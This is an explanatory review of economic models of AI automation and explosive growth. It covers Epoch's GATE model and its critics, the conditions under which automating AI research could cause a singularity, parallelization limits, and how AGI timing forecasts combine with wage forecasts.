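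By default, the requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, and the largest training run at the start is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. These are 10.8 powers of ten apart, and Epoch sets the FLOP gap at 55 percent of that distance, or 5.9 powers of ten.

As in Davidson's simulation, more computation on each task can make up for less training. In *GATE*, using a hundred times as much computation on a task makes up for a training run a tenth as large. AI can use at most 100,000 times the minimum computation on a task, which makes up for a training run about 1/300 as large. AI therefore starts on new tasks once the training run is a little over 200 times its 2025 size, and it can do every task with a training run of 10^34 FLOP instead of 10^36.5.

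Being able to do a task isn't enough, because running the AI also takes compute. The model counts "digital workers":

digital workers on a task = compute used on the task ÷ compute that matches one person

Matching one person takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks, roughly what an early program for reading printed characters needed, and 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch got the higher figure by starting from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for the human brain, about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, and multiplying it by 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient. Epoch assumes that 10^28 operations a year were available for running AI in 2025, enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only ten thousand on the hardest. If AGI arrived before people had built many more chips, it would replace few workers in the hardest jobs.

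### From automated tasks to output

People and digital workers substitute for each other perfectly in any task that AI can do. The model combines all tasks into a total amount of work, E, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Output also depends on ordinary capital, K:

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

General productivity, A, is constant. AI raises output only by adding workers and never by inventing a better drug or a better factory.

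Davidson's formula for the largest possible gain shows how much this can matter. Suppose the automated share rises from 10 to 30 percent, digital workers are plentiful, and people move to the remaining tasks. E then rises by 89 percent and output by 51 percent, even without new factories. Output grows by 23 percent a year if the change takes two years, and by 2.1 percent a year if it takes twenty. Growth before full automation therefore depends mostly on how fast the automated share rises, which depends on investment.

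Higher output gives the planner more to invest, and the cycle begins again.

### The planner

The planner maximizes the total value of people's consumption, discounting the value of future consumption by 5 percent a year. The parameter η, which measures people's unwillingness to postpone consumption, is 1.45.

These preferences make large sacrifices worthwhile. Suppose the world gives up a quarter of its consumption for one year to speed up automation. If automation is about to double consumption permanently, the sacrifice has to bring the doubling forward by about six months to be worthwhile. If the doubling is ten years away, the sacrifice has to bring it forward by about ten months.

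The planner knows the training requirement and the FLOP gap from the beginning, so it invests long before AI yields any return. Buying chips quickly also costs more, so the planner can't wait until AGI is close and then buy everything at once.

A computer searches for the best plan because no formula gives it. The plan consists of five decisions a year for 160 years, or 800 numbers. The computer starts from a guess and changes the numbers step by step in whatever direction increases the value of consumption. Each plan implies a size for the largest training run in each year. AI can do every task once that size, with the help of extra computation when the AI is in use, reaches the requirement.

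### What the planner takes as given

Investment is endogenous in *GATE*, but the planner can't influence how much compute AGI takes or whether compute is enough. Users can change these inputs within limits:

| Input | Default | Allowed range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's comparison with the brain and evolution |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance from the 2025 training run to the requirement | 55% | 40% to 80% | Weak evidence on which tasks AI might do within a decade |
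| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Past spending on computers and past changes in work |
| Limit of software efficiency, compared with 2025 | 10,000 times | 50 to 100 million times | Three rough arguments |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.6 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Estimates for capital and labor in the whole economy |

The model also assumes that enough compute eventually automates everything. It has no setting in which a lack of data or a failure to find the right algorithm permanently prevents full automation.

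The default requirement may be too high even if Cotra's estimates are right. Those estimates were for 2020 algorithms, whereas *GATE* measures effective compute with 2025 algorithms, and Epoch mentions no conversion. At the rate of algorithmic progress the paper cites, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, five years would lower the requirement by two orders of magnitude.

Even with software at its limit, a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP takes 10^30 actual operations. According to research the paper cites, the time needed to move data between chips severely limits training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. *GATE* leaves this limit out, so full automation could come later than the model predicts.

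The FLOP gap is a share of the distance, so raising the requirement also widens the gap. If the requirement rises by four powers of ten, the point at which AI starts on new tasks rises by only 1.8 powers of ten. Entering a very high requirement therefore delays the end of automation much more than its beginning.

Benzell and Fradkin (2025) tried out the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their economics podcast. When they set the requirement for full automation to the highest value allowed, full automation moved to the second half of the century, but growth still reached 10 percent a year by 2030. Lowering the FLOP gap from 55 to 40 percent moved the growth boom from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin found it suspicious that an input nobody can estimate has so much influence. Benzell objected that a good model should at least allow for the possibility that AI never takes off.

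### The forecasts and the record

The launch post for *GATE* reports three main results. Investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, about fifty times its level when the post was published. Even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, which takes roughly a decade, the economy grows by 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times its historical average of 3 percent.

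These results put *GATE* among the more extreme forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares it with forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. By 2035, the highest and lowest forecasts are nearly a quadrillion dollars apart.

The default run starts in 2025, so it is easy to check against events. The launch post puts the planner's first-year spending on AI at 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), a later account by two of the model's developers, puts it at $25 trillion, or 24 percent. In reality, the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the $25 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in data centers, computing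 hardware and networking had doubled to 1.4 percent of US GDP by the first quarter of 2026. It would have to double four more times to reach the planner's share.

The 23 percent growth forecast is for 2027, so nobody can check it yet. But the world economy grew by about 3 percent in 2025, close to its recent average, and showed no sign in 2026 of accelerating that much. Potlogea and Ho call the forecast extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put its probability at about one in a thousand.

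The error in the date of full automation is probably much smaller than the error in spending. Costs rise so steeply that fifty times the money buys only about four times as many chips, and with λ at 0.14 it speeds up research by a factor of only 1.7. Other default inputs seem to make progress too slow. The default growth rate of 70 percent a year, compounded continuously, doubles software efficiency every year, while Genewein and colleagues estimate that it triples. So the default run has far too much investment, but its date for full automation, which Benzell put at 2035 or 2040, isn't necessarily too early.

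### Why the planner spends so much more than investors

Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's spending to the value of automating labor. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. An investment of $25 trillion could easily pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by a year.

Real investors might spend less because they can't capture the full value of what they create, or because they expect regulation, high taxes or expensive robots. They may also find it hard to imagine such a large change. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that investors may instead see flaws in the model, and say they can't tell which explanation matters most. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, before counting the harm AI might do.

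That evidence is weak because the planner knows that 10^36.5 FLOP will automate everything, and no investor knows that. The planner therefore faces no risk of spending trillions on AI that never becomes good enough. An investor who doubts that 10^36.5 FLOP will be enough can reasonably spend much less, even if the rest of the model is right.

### Adding frictions

Epoch built three optional add-ons to make the model less aggressive.

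The "R&D wedge" represents companies that capture only part of the value of their research. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the model divides research spending by a constant. Potlogea and Ho set the constant to ten and found that first-year investment barely changed. This is partly because the research law raises spending to the power of 0.14, so dividing spending by ten reduces its effect by only 28 percent. But if a company captured only a tenth of the value of its research, its return would fall by 90 percent. The wedge is therefore a poor test of whether spillovers hold investment back.

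Another add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The planner considers several possible automation curves. One continues to 100 percent, and the others follow it up to some point and then level off. The planner rules out a curve once AI passes the point where that curve levels off. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume a 50 percent chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Combined with the wedge, this reduced first-year investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than people actually invest.

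Uncertainty holds the planner back only at first. In every run, the true curve is the one that reaches 100 percent, so the planner in this example is certain again once AI can do more than 30 percent of tasks. The planner's uncertainty can delay full automation, but there are no runs in which AI falls permanently short of it.

The third add-on prevents people from changing tasks. Someone whose task AI takes over can keep doing it alongside digital workers but can't move to the tasks where people are still scarce. In the earlier example, where the automated share rises from 10 to 30 percent, this restriction reduces the increase in output from 51 percent to 29 percent.

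With all three add-ons, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their peak. Growth exceeds 30 percent around the time of full automation. In the default run, growth passes 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks matter less than they had expected. Stronger bottlenecks alone do not prevent an acceleration. With the lowest elasticity allowed, 0.17, output in the example rises by 22 percent, which is still growth of 10 percent a year if it happens within two years. But neither the add-ons nor a lower elasticity accounts for the time organizations need to start using AI. If AI could do 30 percent of tasks in 2027 and businesses took until 2045 to adjust, growth would be modest even with the default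 elasticity.

### Too fast or too slow

Benzell and Fradkin focus on adoption and physical work. Benzell supposes that a quarter of jobs can be done remotely. Robots take years to build, so 20 percent growth by 2027 would require AI to take over nearly all of those remote jobs almost at once. Fradkin adds that organizations usually spend years reorganizing around a new technology before their output rises. *GATE* assumes that digital workers can do physical tasks without special equipment, and Epoch lists this among the reasons for the model's unrealistic results.

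They also object to using one elasticity for every pair of tasks. Trimming hedges and pouring coffee may substitute for each other quite easily, while other tasks are useless without each other. Benzell argues that these close complements, though a minority, would hold back the economy, and recommends an elasticity lower than the average across pairs of tasks. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch, thinks that the relationship between people and AI will also change over time. AI that handles routine work can make an experienced employee more valuable at first, and a later version may supervise or replace that employee. A fixed elasticity can't represent this change, and Golub suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions depend on keeping the elasticity fixed.

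Critics also question the planner's perfect coordination. Because several leading companies train similar models, Benzell would divide the training compute by five. That is only 0.7 orders of magnitude, and he thinks it might delay AI by a single year. Competition could also lead companies to invest too much, because each wants to be first. Golub points out that AI research can cause harm that companies don't pay for, such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons. Slower investment than the planner's might then be better for society, which further weakens the case that the world is underinvesting.

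Benzell's main complaint is about how *GATE* treats saving. Workers now receive about two thirds of income, but in *GATE* nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. Global investment then depends on how much those owners save, yet the model does not distinguish owners from workers. Benzell would let users enter a saving rate. This would be more transparent, but it would make investment partly an assumption. *GATE* differs from the other timing models in that it calculates investment.

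The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, considers the model far too conservative. He argues that its treatment of research amounts to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The research law includes spending but not AI researchers, so automation speeds up research only by making the world richer. If the world economy were twice as large and spent the same share on research, progress would be 10 percent faster. In METR's model, automating 99 percent of AI research makes it 2.7 times as productive. Greenblatt adds that *GATE* allocates no compute to experiments, although he believes AI companies use more compute for research than for training or for useful work. Even the model's most aggressive preset, its 95th-percentile scenario, was much slower than his median forecast.

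The limit on software also supports Greenblatt's side. Epoch considered three ways to estimate how much more efficient algorithms could become. Extending the past trend for another decade gives about four powers of ten, which is the default in *GATE*. An image-recognition example gives about ten, and a comparison with human learning gives about twelve. Potlogea and Ho concede that a software-only explosion, as people usually imagine it, is impossible in *GATE*, because software could improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent.

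Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both directions makes it unreasonable to be very confident either way about explosive growth. They would reject a probability below 1 percent or above 99 percent that annual growth will exceed 30 percent this century. The objections mostly concern different years, so they don't cancel out. Slow adoption and a lack of robots make *GATE*'s forecasts for the late 2020s too high. The model also leaves out automated research, which matters more once AI can do much of that work, so its forecasts of later growth could be too low.

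Potlogea and Ho also say they find it hard to understand economists who are sure that AI won't greatly accelerate growth. *GATE* is a good reply to those who accept full automation but expect bottlenecks to keep growth ordinary. But every run assumes full automation, so the results can't be used to answer economists who doubt full automation itself.

### A model without prices

*GATE* reports no wages, prices or interest rates because it has no markets, only a planner who assigns people and chips to tasks directly. To calculate what workers earn or what AI companies charge, Epoch would have to assume how those companies compete, which it chose not to do. The model therefore can't show whether wages collapse before full automation, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model.

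Golub notes that complete markets would produce the same outcome as the planner's choices, apart from the effects of research spillovers. So an economist can put the planner's preferences into Chow and colleagues' formula for the real interest rate, leaving out the risk of extinction. If consumption per person grew by 20 percent a year, the rate would be 34 percent. Actual long-term rates are under 3 percent, so bond investors aren't certain of such growth, though they may still consider it quite possible. Epoch wants to add markets to later versions partly because prices respond to expectations and could reveal a mistake in the model years before growth does.

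Epoch AI describes the model's results as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own views, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. Besides the doubtful inputs, another problem is that the computer may stop at a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than a very different one. An odd result may therefore reflect a poor search and have no economic meaning. Epoch recommends changing the inputs slightly when a result looks strange. If the answer changes a great deal, the computer has probably not found the best plan.

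## Conditions for explosive growth when AI research is automated

In *GATE*, AI never does research itself, so automation speeds up progress only by making the world richer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that AI takes over certain shares of research and production, and derives whether growth then becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years of taking place. The model doesn't predict when that will happen.

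### How progress feeds back

The model uses the research law from the first section, in which φ measures how much harder each advance becomes. Davidson and colleagues set φ to about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for research in the rest of the economy. To keep software improving at a steady rate, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. For each doubling, effort has to rise by only 15 percent in hardware but more than eightfold in the rest of the economy.

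Progress in one field can make up for diminishing returns in another. Better chips can run more AI researchers to work on software, and better algorithms get more chip design out of the same data center. Economists call fields linked in this way an innovation network.

Economic output is another link in the feedback loop, because a richer economy buys more chips. General research contributes to this link by raising output. Restrepo's model lacks the link, since it assumes a growth rate for compute, and it has no singularity. The link can also work within a single company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company with rising revenue can afford more chips and data even if GDP has barely changed.

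Automation determines how strong each link is. Suppose AI does a fifth of hardware research and tasks substitute for each other moderately well (σ = 1). An extra 1 percent of effective compute then adds 0.2 percent to hardware research effort. This eventually improves chips by 1 percent (0.2 divided by φ, which is also 0.2). That gain matches the original increase in compute, so growth can continue without any more people or outside money.

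### The explosion condition

Adding up all the ways in which 1 percent more effective compute leads to further effective compute gives a simplified version of the condition for explosive growth:

f_S ÷ φ_S + f_H ÷ φ_H + f_G ÷ φ_G + f_Y > 1

Here f is the automated share of software research (S), hardware research (H), general research (G) and the production of goods and services (Y). Production has no φ because goods don't get harder to produce as more are made. The general version allows any number of fields and any pattern of links between them. A matrix records how much each field's progress speeds up every other field, and growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than one.

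Davidson and colleagues report several levels of automation that reach the threshold, and the simplified sum roughly reproduces them:

| Automation | Software | Hardware | General research | Production | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent of everything | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 17 percent of software and hardware research | 0.17 | 0.85 | – | – | 1.02 |
| 20 percent of hardware research | – | 1.00 | – | – | 1.00 |
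| All software research | 1.00 | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5 percent of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.32 |

The simplified sum in the first row is slightly below one because it leaves out ordinary capital, such as factories, which also grows with output. If ordinary capital is included and earns 40 percent of income, the sum reaches one at 13.3 percent automation.

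With a single kind of research, the condition becomes f_R ÷ φ + f > 1, the same as the condition for a singularity in Korinek and Suh's extension. In their basic model, machines do all production but no research after AGI, so the sum is exactly one and growth settles at a steady 18 percent.

The thresholds are low mostly because φ for hardware is 0.2, and dividing the automated share of hardware research by 0.2 multiplies it by five. If φ for hardware were 0.4, AI would have to do 40 percent of hardware research to reach the threshold through hardware alone, or 29 percent of both software and hardware research. The value of 0.2 reflects decades of rapid progress in chips, which Thompson and colleagues expect to run into physical limits.

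A loop through hardware is also slow, because engineers have to design a better chip and a factory has to make it in large numbers before it can help with further research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which draws on related mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, nevertheless rates the hardware loops as more likely than the software loop to sustain accelerating progress. It puts the chance at about 50 percent for software by itself, about 65 percent for improvements in chip technology, and about 80 percent for the production of more chips.

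### Six years from an unknown start

Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of feedback relative to diminishing returns, not on any date or growth rate. The result would be the same if every process in the economy ran at half speed. To work out when growth would explode, a modeler also has to know how fast technology is improving when the feedback starts.

A single loop shows how the time depends on both. If AI does all software research, software grows at a rate proportional to S^(1−φ), with λ set to one. When φ is below one, software efficiency goes to infinity after:

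years to singularity = 1 ÷ [(1 − φ) × starting growth rate]

Suppose software initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year. The singularity comes after 5 years if φ is 0.8, after 20 years if it is 0.95, and after 100 years if it is 0.99. All three values meet the condition, but close to the threshold a small error in φ can change the date by decades. Davidson and colleagues' values put software research by itself right at the threshold.

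Their six-year figure comes from a simulation with several loops, calibrated to trends in AI progress. The sum for that case is 1.32, so the result doesn't depend on a tiny margin above one. But they impose the automation on the model as a shock. If AI took over software research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the simulation would give a singularity by 2033, and if it did so in 2040, by 2046.

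Full automation of software research is also a narrower milestone than AGI. Predicting AGI requires knowing when that milestone will come and how much further AI must improve afterwards, and the explosion condition does not specify either.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and left out feedback through the economy. AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9 percent per point, based on how much AI companies say their engineers have sped up.

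That is 60 percent of the required strength. If the loop stayed at that strength, long-run software growth would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times what it would be without feedback. Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out the loop reaching the threshold soon. Their estimate dates from September 2026, before METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

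### How strong the returns are

Economists can estimate the returns to software research, which are roughly 1 ÷ φ, by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses continuous growth rates of 92 percent a year for efficiency and 86 percent for research staff. The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli compares it with earlier estimates from several fields:

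| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, so past data are not enough to determine whether software research could sustain an acceleration without more hardware or investment.

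The six-year scenario is less demanding, because the 5 percent automation elsewhere contributes 0.32 to the sum and software has to supply only the remaining 0.68. Even the estimate for chess is high enough. Judging from the interval Tadepalli reports, returns exceed 0.68 in roughly 85 percent of that paper's simulations, compared with 56 percent for a threshold of one. A little automation outside software could therefore make an explosion likely, rather than about as likely as not, provided that hardware research has such high returns.

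The biggest problem is measuring how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold a year, for all improvements combined. Dividing each by the same growth in staff gives returns from 0.5 to 2.7. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent.

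The estimated returns also depend on what counts as research effort. The 86 percent covers only staff, but AI companies also use a lot of compute for experiments. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments made up half of research effort and their compute grew at that rate, the returns would be 0.9 instead of 1.07. AI researchers would then supply only half of the effort, so even full automation of their work would contribute 0.45 to the sum, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need. Tadepalli leaves this bottleneck out and acknowledges that it could prevent an explosion.

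### The tasks left for people

The simplified sum assumes that σ is one, which lets a small automated share have a large effect as long as compute keeps growing. If tasks are poor substitutes (σ below one), the tasks that only humans can do soon limit output. With σ = ½, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, unlimited AI that can do 5 percent of hardware research raises hardware research output by at most 11 percent. Beyond that, more compute doesn't help until AI can do more of the tasks.

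Automating a fixed 5 or 13 percent of tasks therefore can't produce a singularity if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation is a crucial assumption. Tadepalli's paper estimates that speed.

Tadepalli distinguishes two kinds of progress in AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute. Explosive growth with fixed compute and staff requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

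Tadepalli measures capability by combining METR's time horizon with data on how long people take to complete METR's tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Excluding gains from larger training runs, the human share of the work shrinks by about 69 percent a year. With σ at 0.61, an explosion would require a decline of only about 28 percent a year.

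Capability passes this test fairly comfortably. It still passes if each doubling automates much less work than Tadepalli assumes, or if tasks can't substitute for each other at all, but it fails if both are true. The estimate also depends on treating METR's 96 tasks as representative of AI research. Those tasks have clear endpoints, and choosing a research direction may be much harder to automate than task length suggests.

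In Tadepalli's simulations, progress in efficiency and capability is fast enough in 49 percent of draws. Only efficiency falls short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The result also doesn't independently confirm that software research is close to the threshold, because Tadepalli relies partly on data from Davidson and colleagues for the growth of research staff.

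Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for an acceleration to stall. Suppose training AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI gets steadily better at improving one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, the total falls only by half. The result would be a "growth spurt" that looks self-sustaining while it lasts. It is most likely in work where AI can easily check its own results, such as making existing code run faster.

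Software progress could also accelerate without much effect on the economy. AI might become superb at optimizing algorithms but improve slowly at work for which it lacks data. The software loop would then continue while the loop through output stayed weak, so even a singularity in software efficiency would not bring explosive economic growth.

### Limits on doing research in parallel

Automation could give an AI company millions of additional researchers, and the models assume that more researchers always speed up progress. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds no new discovery, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at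 the same time and combine the results.

The usual research law accounts for some duplication through the exponent λ, but it doesn't limit how fast technology can grow, so with enough researchers, technology could double in ten minutes. Trammell considers this implausible because engineers have to find an improvement, make the change and test it before they know what to try next. AI research has similar delays. Each step of a training run depends on the previous one, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. A million AI researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

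Trammell calls the tools that raise this ceiling parallelization technology. They include faster chips, better simulators and systems for coordinating teams of AI agents. How fast they improve determines what happens after automation:

| The ceiling on useful research effort | Growth after automation |
|---|---|
| Rises at least as fast as the supply of AI research | Explodes as in the usual model |
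| Rises more slowly, but fast enough to outrun diminishing returns | Explodes later |
| Rises just fast enough to offset diminishing returns | Jumps to a higher rate and stays there |

The earlier example with φ = 0.8 shows how much the ceiling could matter. If usable research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, the singularity comes after 5 years. If a 1 percent improvement in software efficiency raises usable effort by only 0.9 percent, the singularity comes after 10 years. At 0.8 percent, software efficiency keeps growing at 100 percent a year and there is no singularity.

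Historical estimates of returns can't rule this out, because they come from a period when researchers were probably scarcer than ways to use them. Estimates below one are still evidence against an explosion with fixed inputs, but estimates above one are no longer enough to predict an explosion. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and measuring the group size at which additional agents stop helping.

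Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion. AI researchers can share code and memories instantly, which might raise the ceiling a lot at the start. They could also become smarter than people, and companies might train them to think in more varied ways. Models that count only researchers leave out these advantages. Tadepalli similarly objects that in such models, enough first-year computer science students could outperform a brilliant AI researcher.

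Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the singularity for a different reason. The equations treat feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped with the next one, but researchers have to find an improvement and often train a new model before they can benefit from it. Ord calls the time taken by each cycle of improvement the generation time, and proves that a singularity requires it to shrink toward zero quickly enough.

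For example, suppose AI capability starts at 1 and grows each year by its own square. With continuous feedback, it reaches infinity after one year. If each generation takes a full year, capability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and about 3.3 million after five. Capability in this second case grows faster than any exponential but is always finite.

Ord expects generation times to reach some minimum, so a period of singular growth would end early. For a forecaster, the delay matters more than whether growth becomes literally infinite, since a several-million-fold improvement would also be transformative. The six-year figure could be too short if each generation of AI takes months to train. But Ord points out that Davidson and colleagues model AI that becomes more efficient without becoming more intelligent, so their model may understate how fast progress could be.

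### Why Anthropic's scenarios show almost no effect

Four months after the NBER published the explosive-growth paper, its co-author Korinek and four other economists released Anthropic's scenarios for 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds well under one percent to labor productivity. Both papers set φ for general research at 3.1, so the difference between their results doesn't come from a more pessimistic assumption about how hard ideas are to find.

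Much of it comes from feedback that the scenarios leave out. They don't model software or hardware research separately, and those are the fields where φ is low and feedback is strong. In the scenarios, AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy. In the long run, 1 percent more research spending raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35 percent, and output rises by no more than that. This loop has a strength of about a third on the scale of the explosion condition, so it can't sustain an acceleration however long it runs.

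Physical work also limits research, since people still have to build equipment and run laboratories. Davidson and colleagues can assume full automation of software research partly because it needs much less physical work than, say, testing a new drug.

The scenarios also end too soon for slow effects to show. The extra research money in the extreme scenario would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Even explosive growth can be slow at first. In a single feedback loop that reaches a singularity after six years, most of the acceleration comes in the final year. After three and a half years, roughly the time from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, the growth rate is only 2.4 times its starting value.

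The scenarios' assumed gain per task already includes the results of AI improving itself, so the small research effect provides little evidence about whether AI research will accelerate. Someone who expects it to accelerate can enter faster growth in the set of tasks AI can do and in the gain per task. Adding the growth from Davidson and colleagues' simulation as well would count the same progress twice.

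## Combining possible dates with economic outcomes

Forecasting wages in 2045 requires probabilities for the date of AGI and a model of how AGI affects wages. A forecaster can take the probabilities from a timing model, take the 2045 wage for each possible date from a conditional model, and compute the weighted average, but only if the date is the only information the two models have to share. Usually they have to share more, because whatever brings AGI sooner can also change the economy it arrives in, and because people who expect AGI save and invest differently beforehand.

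### Averaging over three dates

Suppose a timing model gives three possible dates, and a conditional model gives the average wage in 2045 for each. The numbers are invented, and today's wage is 100:

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Wage in 2045 | Probability × wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| 2040 | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 2060 | 30% | 150 | 45 |

The expected wage is 8 + 20 + 45, or 73. Running the conditional model only once, at the average date of 2044, would give a wage of 40, because AGI would have arrived by 2045. That result ignores the 30 percent chance that people are still well paid.

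The average can also mislead, since none of the three dates leads to a wage near 73. A worker deciding how much to save should care more about the 70 percent chance of earning 40. Interest rates also depend on the spread of outcomes. In a 2026 NBER paper, Wachter and Wachter find expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. If normal growth is 2 percent and η is one, the simple interest-rate formula from the section on market prices implies that the safe rate would rise by five percentage points. In their model it rises by only about half a point, probably in part because people also save to protect themselves against bad outcomes.

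The probabilities need updating as years go by. If 2030 passes without AGI and people learn nothing else, the chance of AGI in 2040 rises to 62.5 percent, the chance of AGI in 2060 rises to 37.5 percent, and the expected wage rises to 81.

Both models also have to use the same definition of AGI. Davidson's simulation and the AI Futures Model give dates for automating cognitive work only, whereas in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios machines eventually do every task. If physical work took another ten years to automate, the dates would become 2040, 2050 and 2070. If the conditional model gave a 2045 wage of 120 for AGI in 2050, the expected wage would then be 8 + 60 + 45, or 113, changing the forecast from a large fall in wages to a modest rise.

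### The same date with different amounts of capital

About ten years into Korinek and Suh's twenty-year scenario, machines can do 80 percent of tasks. Their wage formula, which the section on growth theory explains, gives very different results at that point depending on how much capital people have built. With general productivity A at 0.5, one unit of labor and an elasticity of substitution of ½:

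| Automated share | Capital | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (the start) | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 80% | 8.1 | 4.19 | 1.40 | 33% |
| 80% | 10 | 4.81 | 1.85 | 38% |

If capital stays at 4.6, wages fall by 56 percent. If capital grows by about 8 percent a year for ten years, reaching 10, wages rise by 32 percent. Wages are unchanged if capital reaches about 8.1.

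Suppose a timing model predicts that machines will do 80 percent of tasks in 2035. This could happen because heavy investment pays for better AI and many more machines. It could also happen because the tasks need less computation than people thought, so AI can do them before anyone has built much more capital. The wage could be 1.85 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so a forecaster who knows only the date can't tell whether workers will be better or worse off.

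Korinek and Suh prove that wages in their model stay between two bounds, however willing people are to postpone consumption. The lower bound assumes that capital never grows. The upper bound assumes that people keep building capital until an additional unit earns only 0.14 a year, just enough to cover wear and impatience. With 80 percent of tasks automated, the lower bound on the wage is 0.62 and the upper bound is 4.16, with capital at about 21.8 in the upper case. This range is too wide to predict even whether wages will rise.

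In the basic model, once machines can do everything, the wage is 0.5 whether capital is 4.6 or 10, but output is 2.8 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. A forecaster can therefore ignore the capital stock when predicting wages after AGI, but not when predicting output or wages during the transition to AGI.

Investment in AI also doesn't automatically add to the capital that raises wages. Korinek and Suh count compute, robots, power plants and factories as one stock of capital, but a chip used only to train models doesn't produce the economy's other goods and services. If companies pay for such chips by building fewer factories, heavy spending on AI could lead to early AGI but add little capital for production outside AI.

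The path of automation can differ too. In the twenty-year scenario, machines take over the same number of tasks every year. Suppose instead that most of the remaining tasks are fairly easy to automate, so machines can do 90 percent of all tasks by year ten but cannot do the last few until year twenty. With capital at 10, the wage in year ten is then 0.60 instead of 1.85, although AGI arrives in year twenty in both cases.

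### Passing on the whole path

The remedy is to pass on the joint path of capital, compute and automation, along with the date. For a timing model that draws its uncertain inputs at random, this means:

1. Run the timing model once and record the capital stock, the compute and the automated share in every year.
2. Calculate wages and output in every year from those numbers.
3. Repeat this for many draws of the inputs, and average only at the end.

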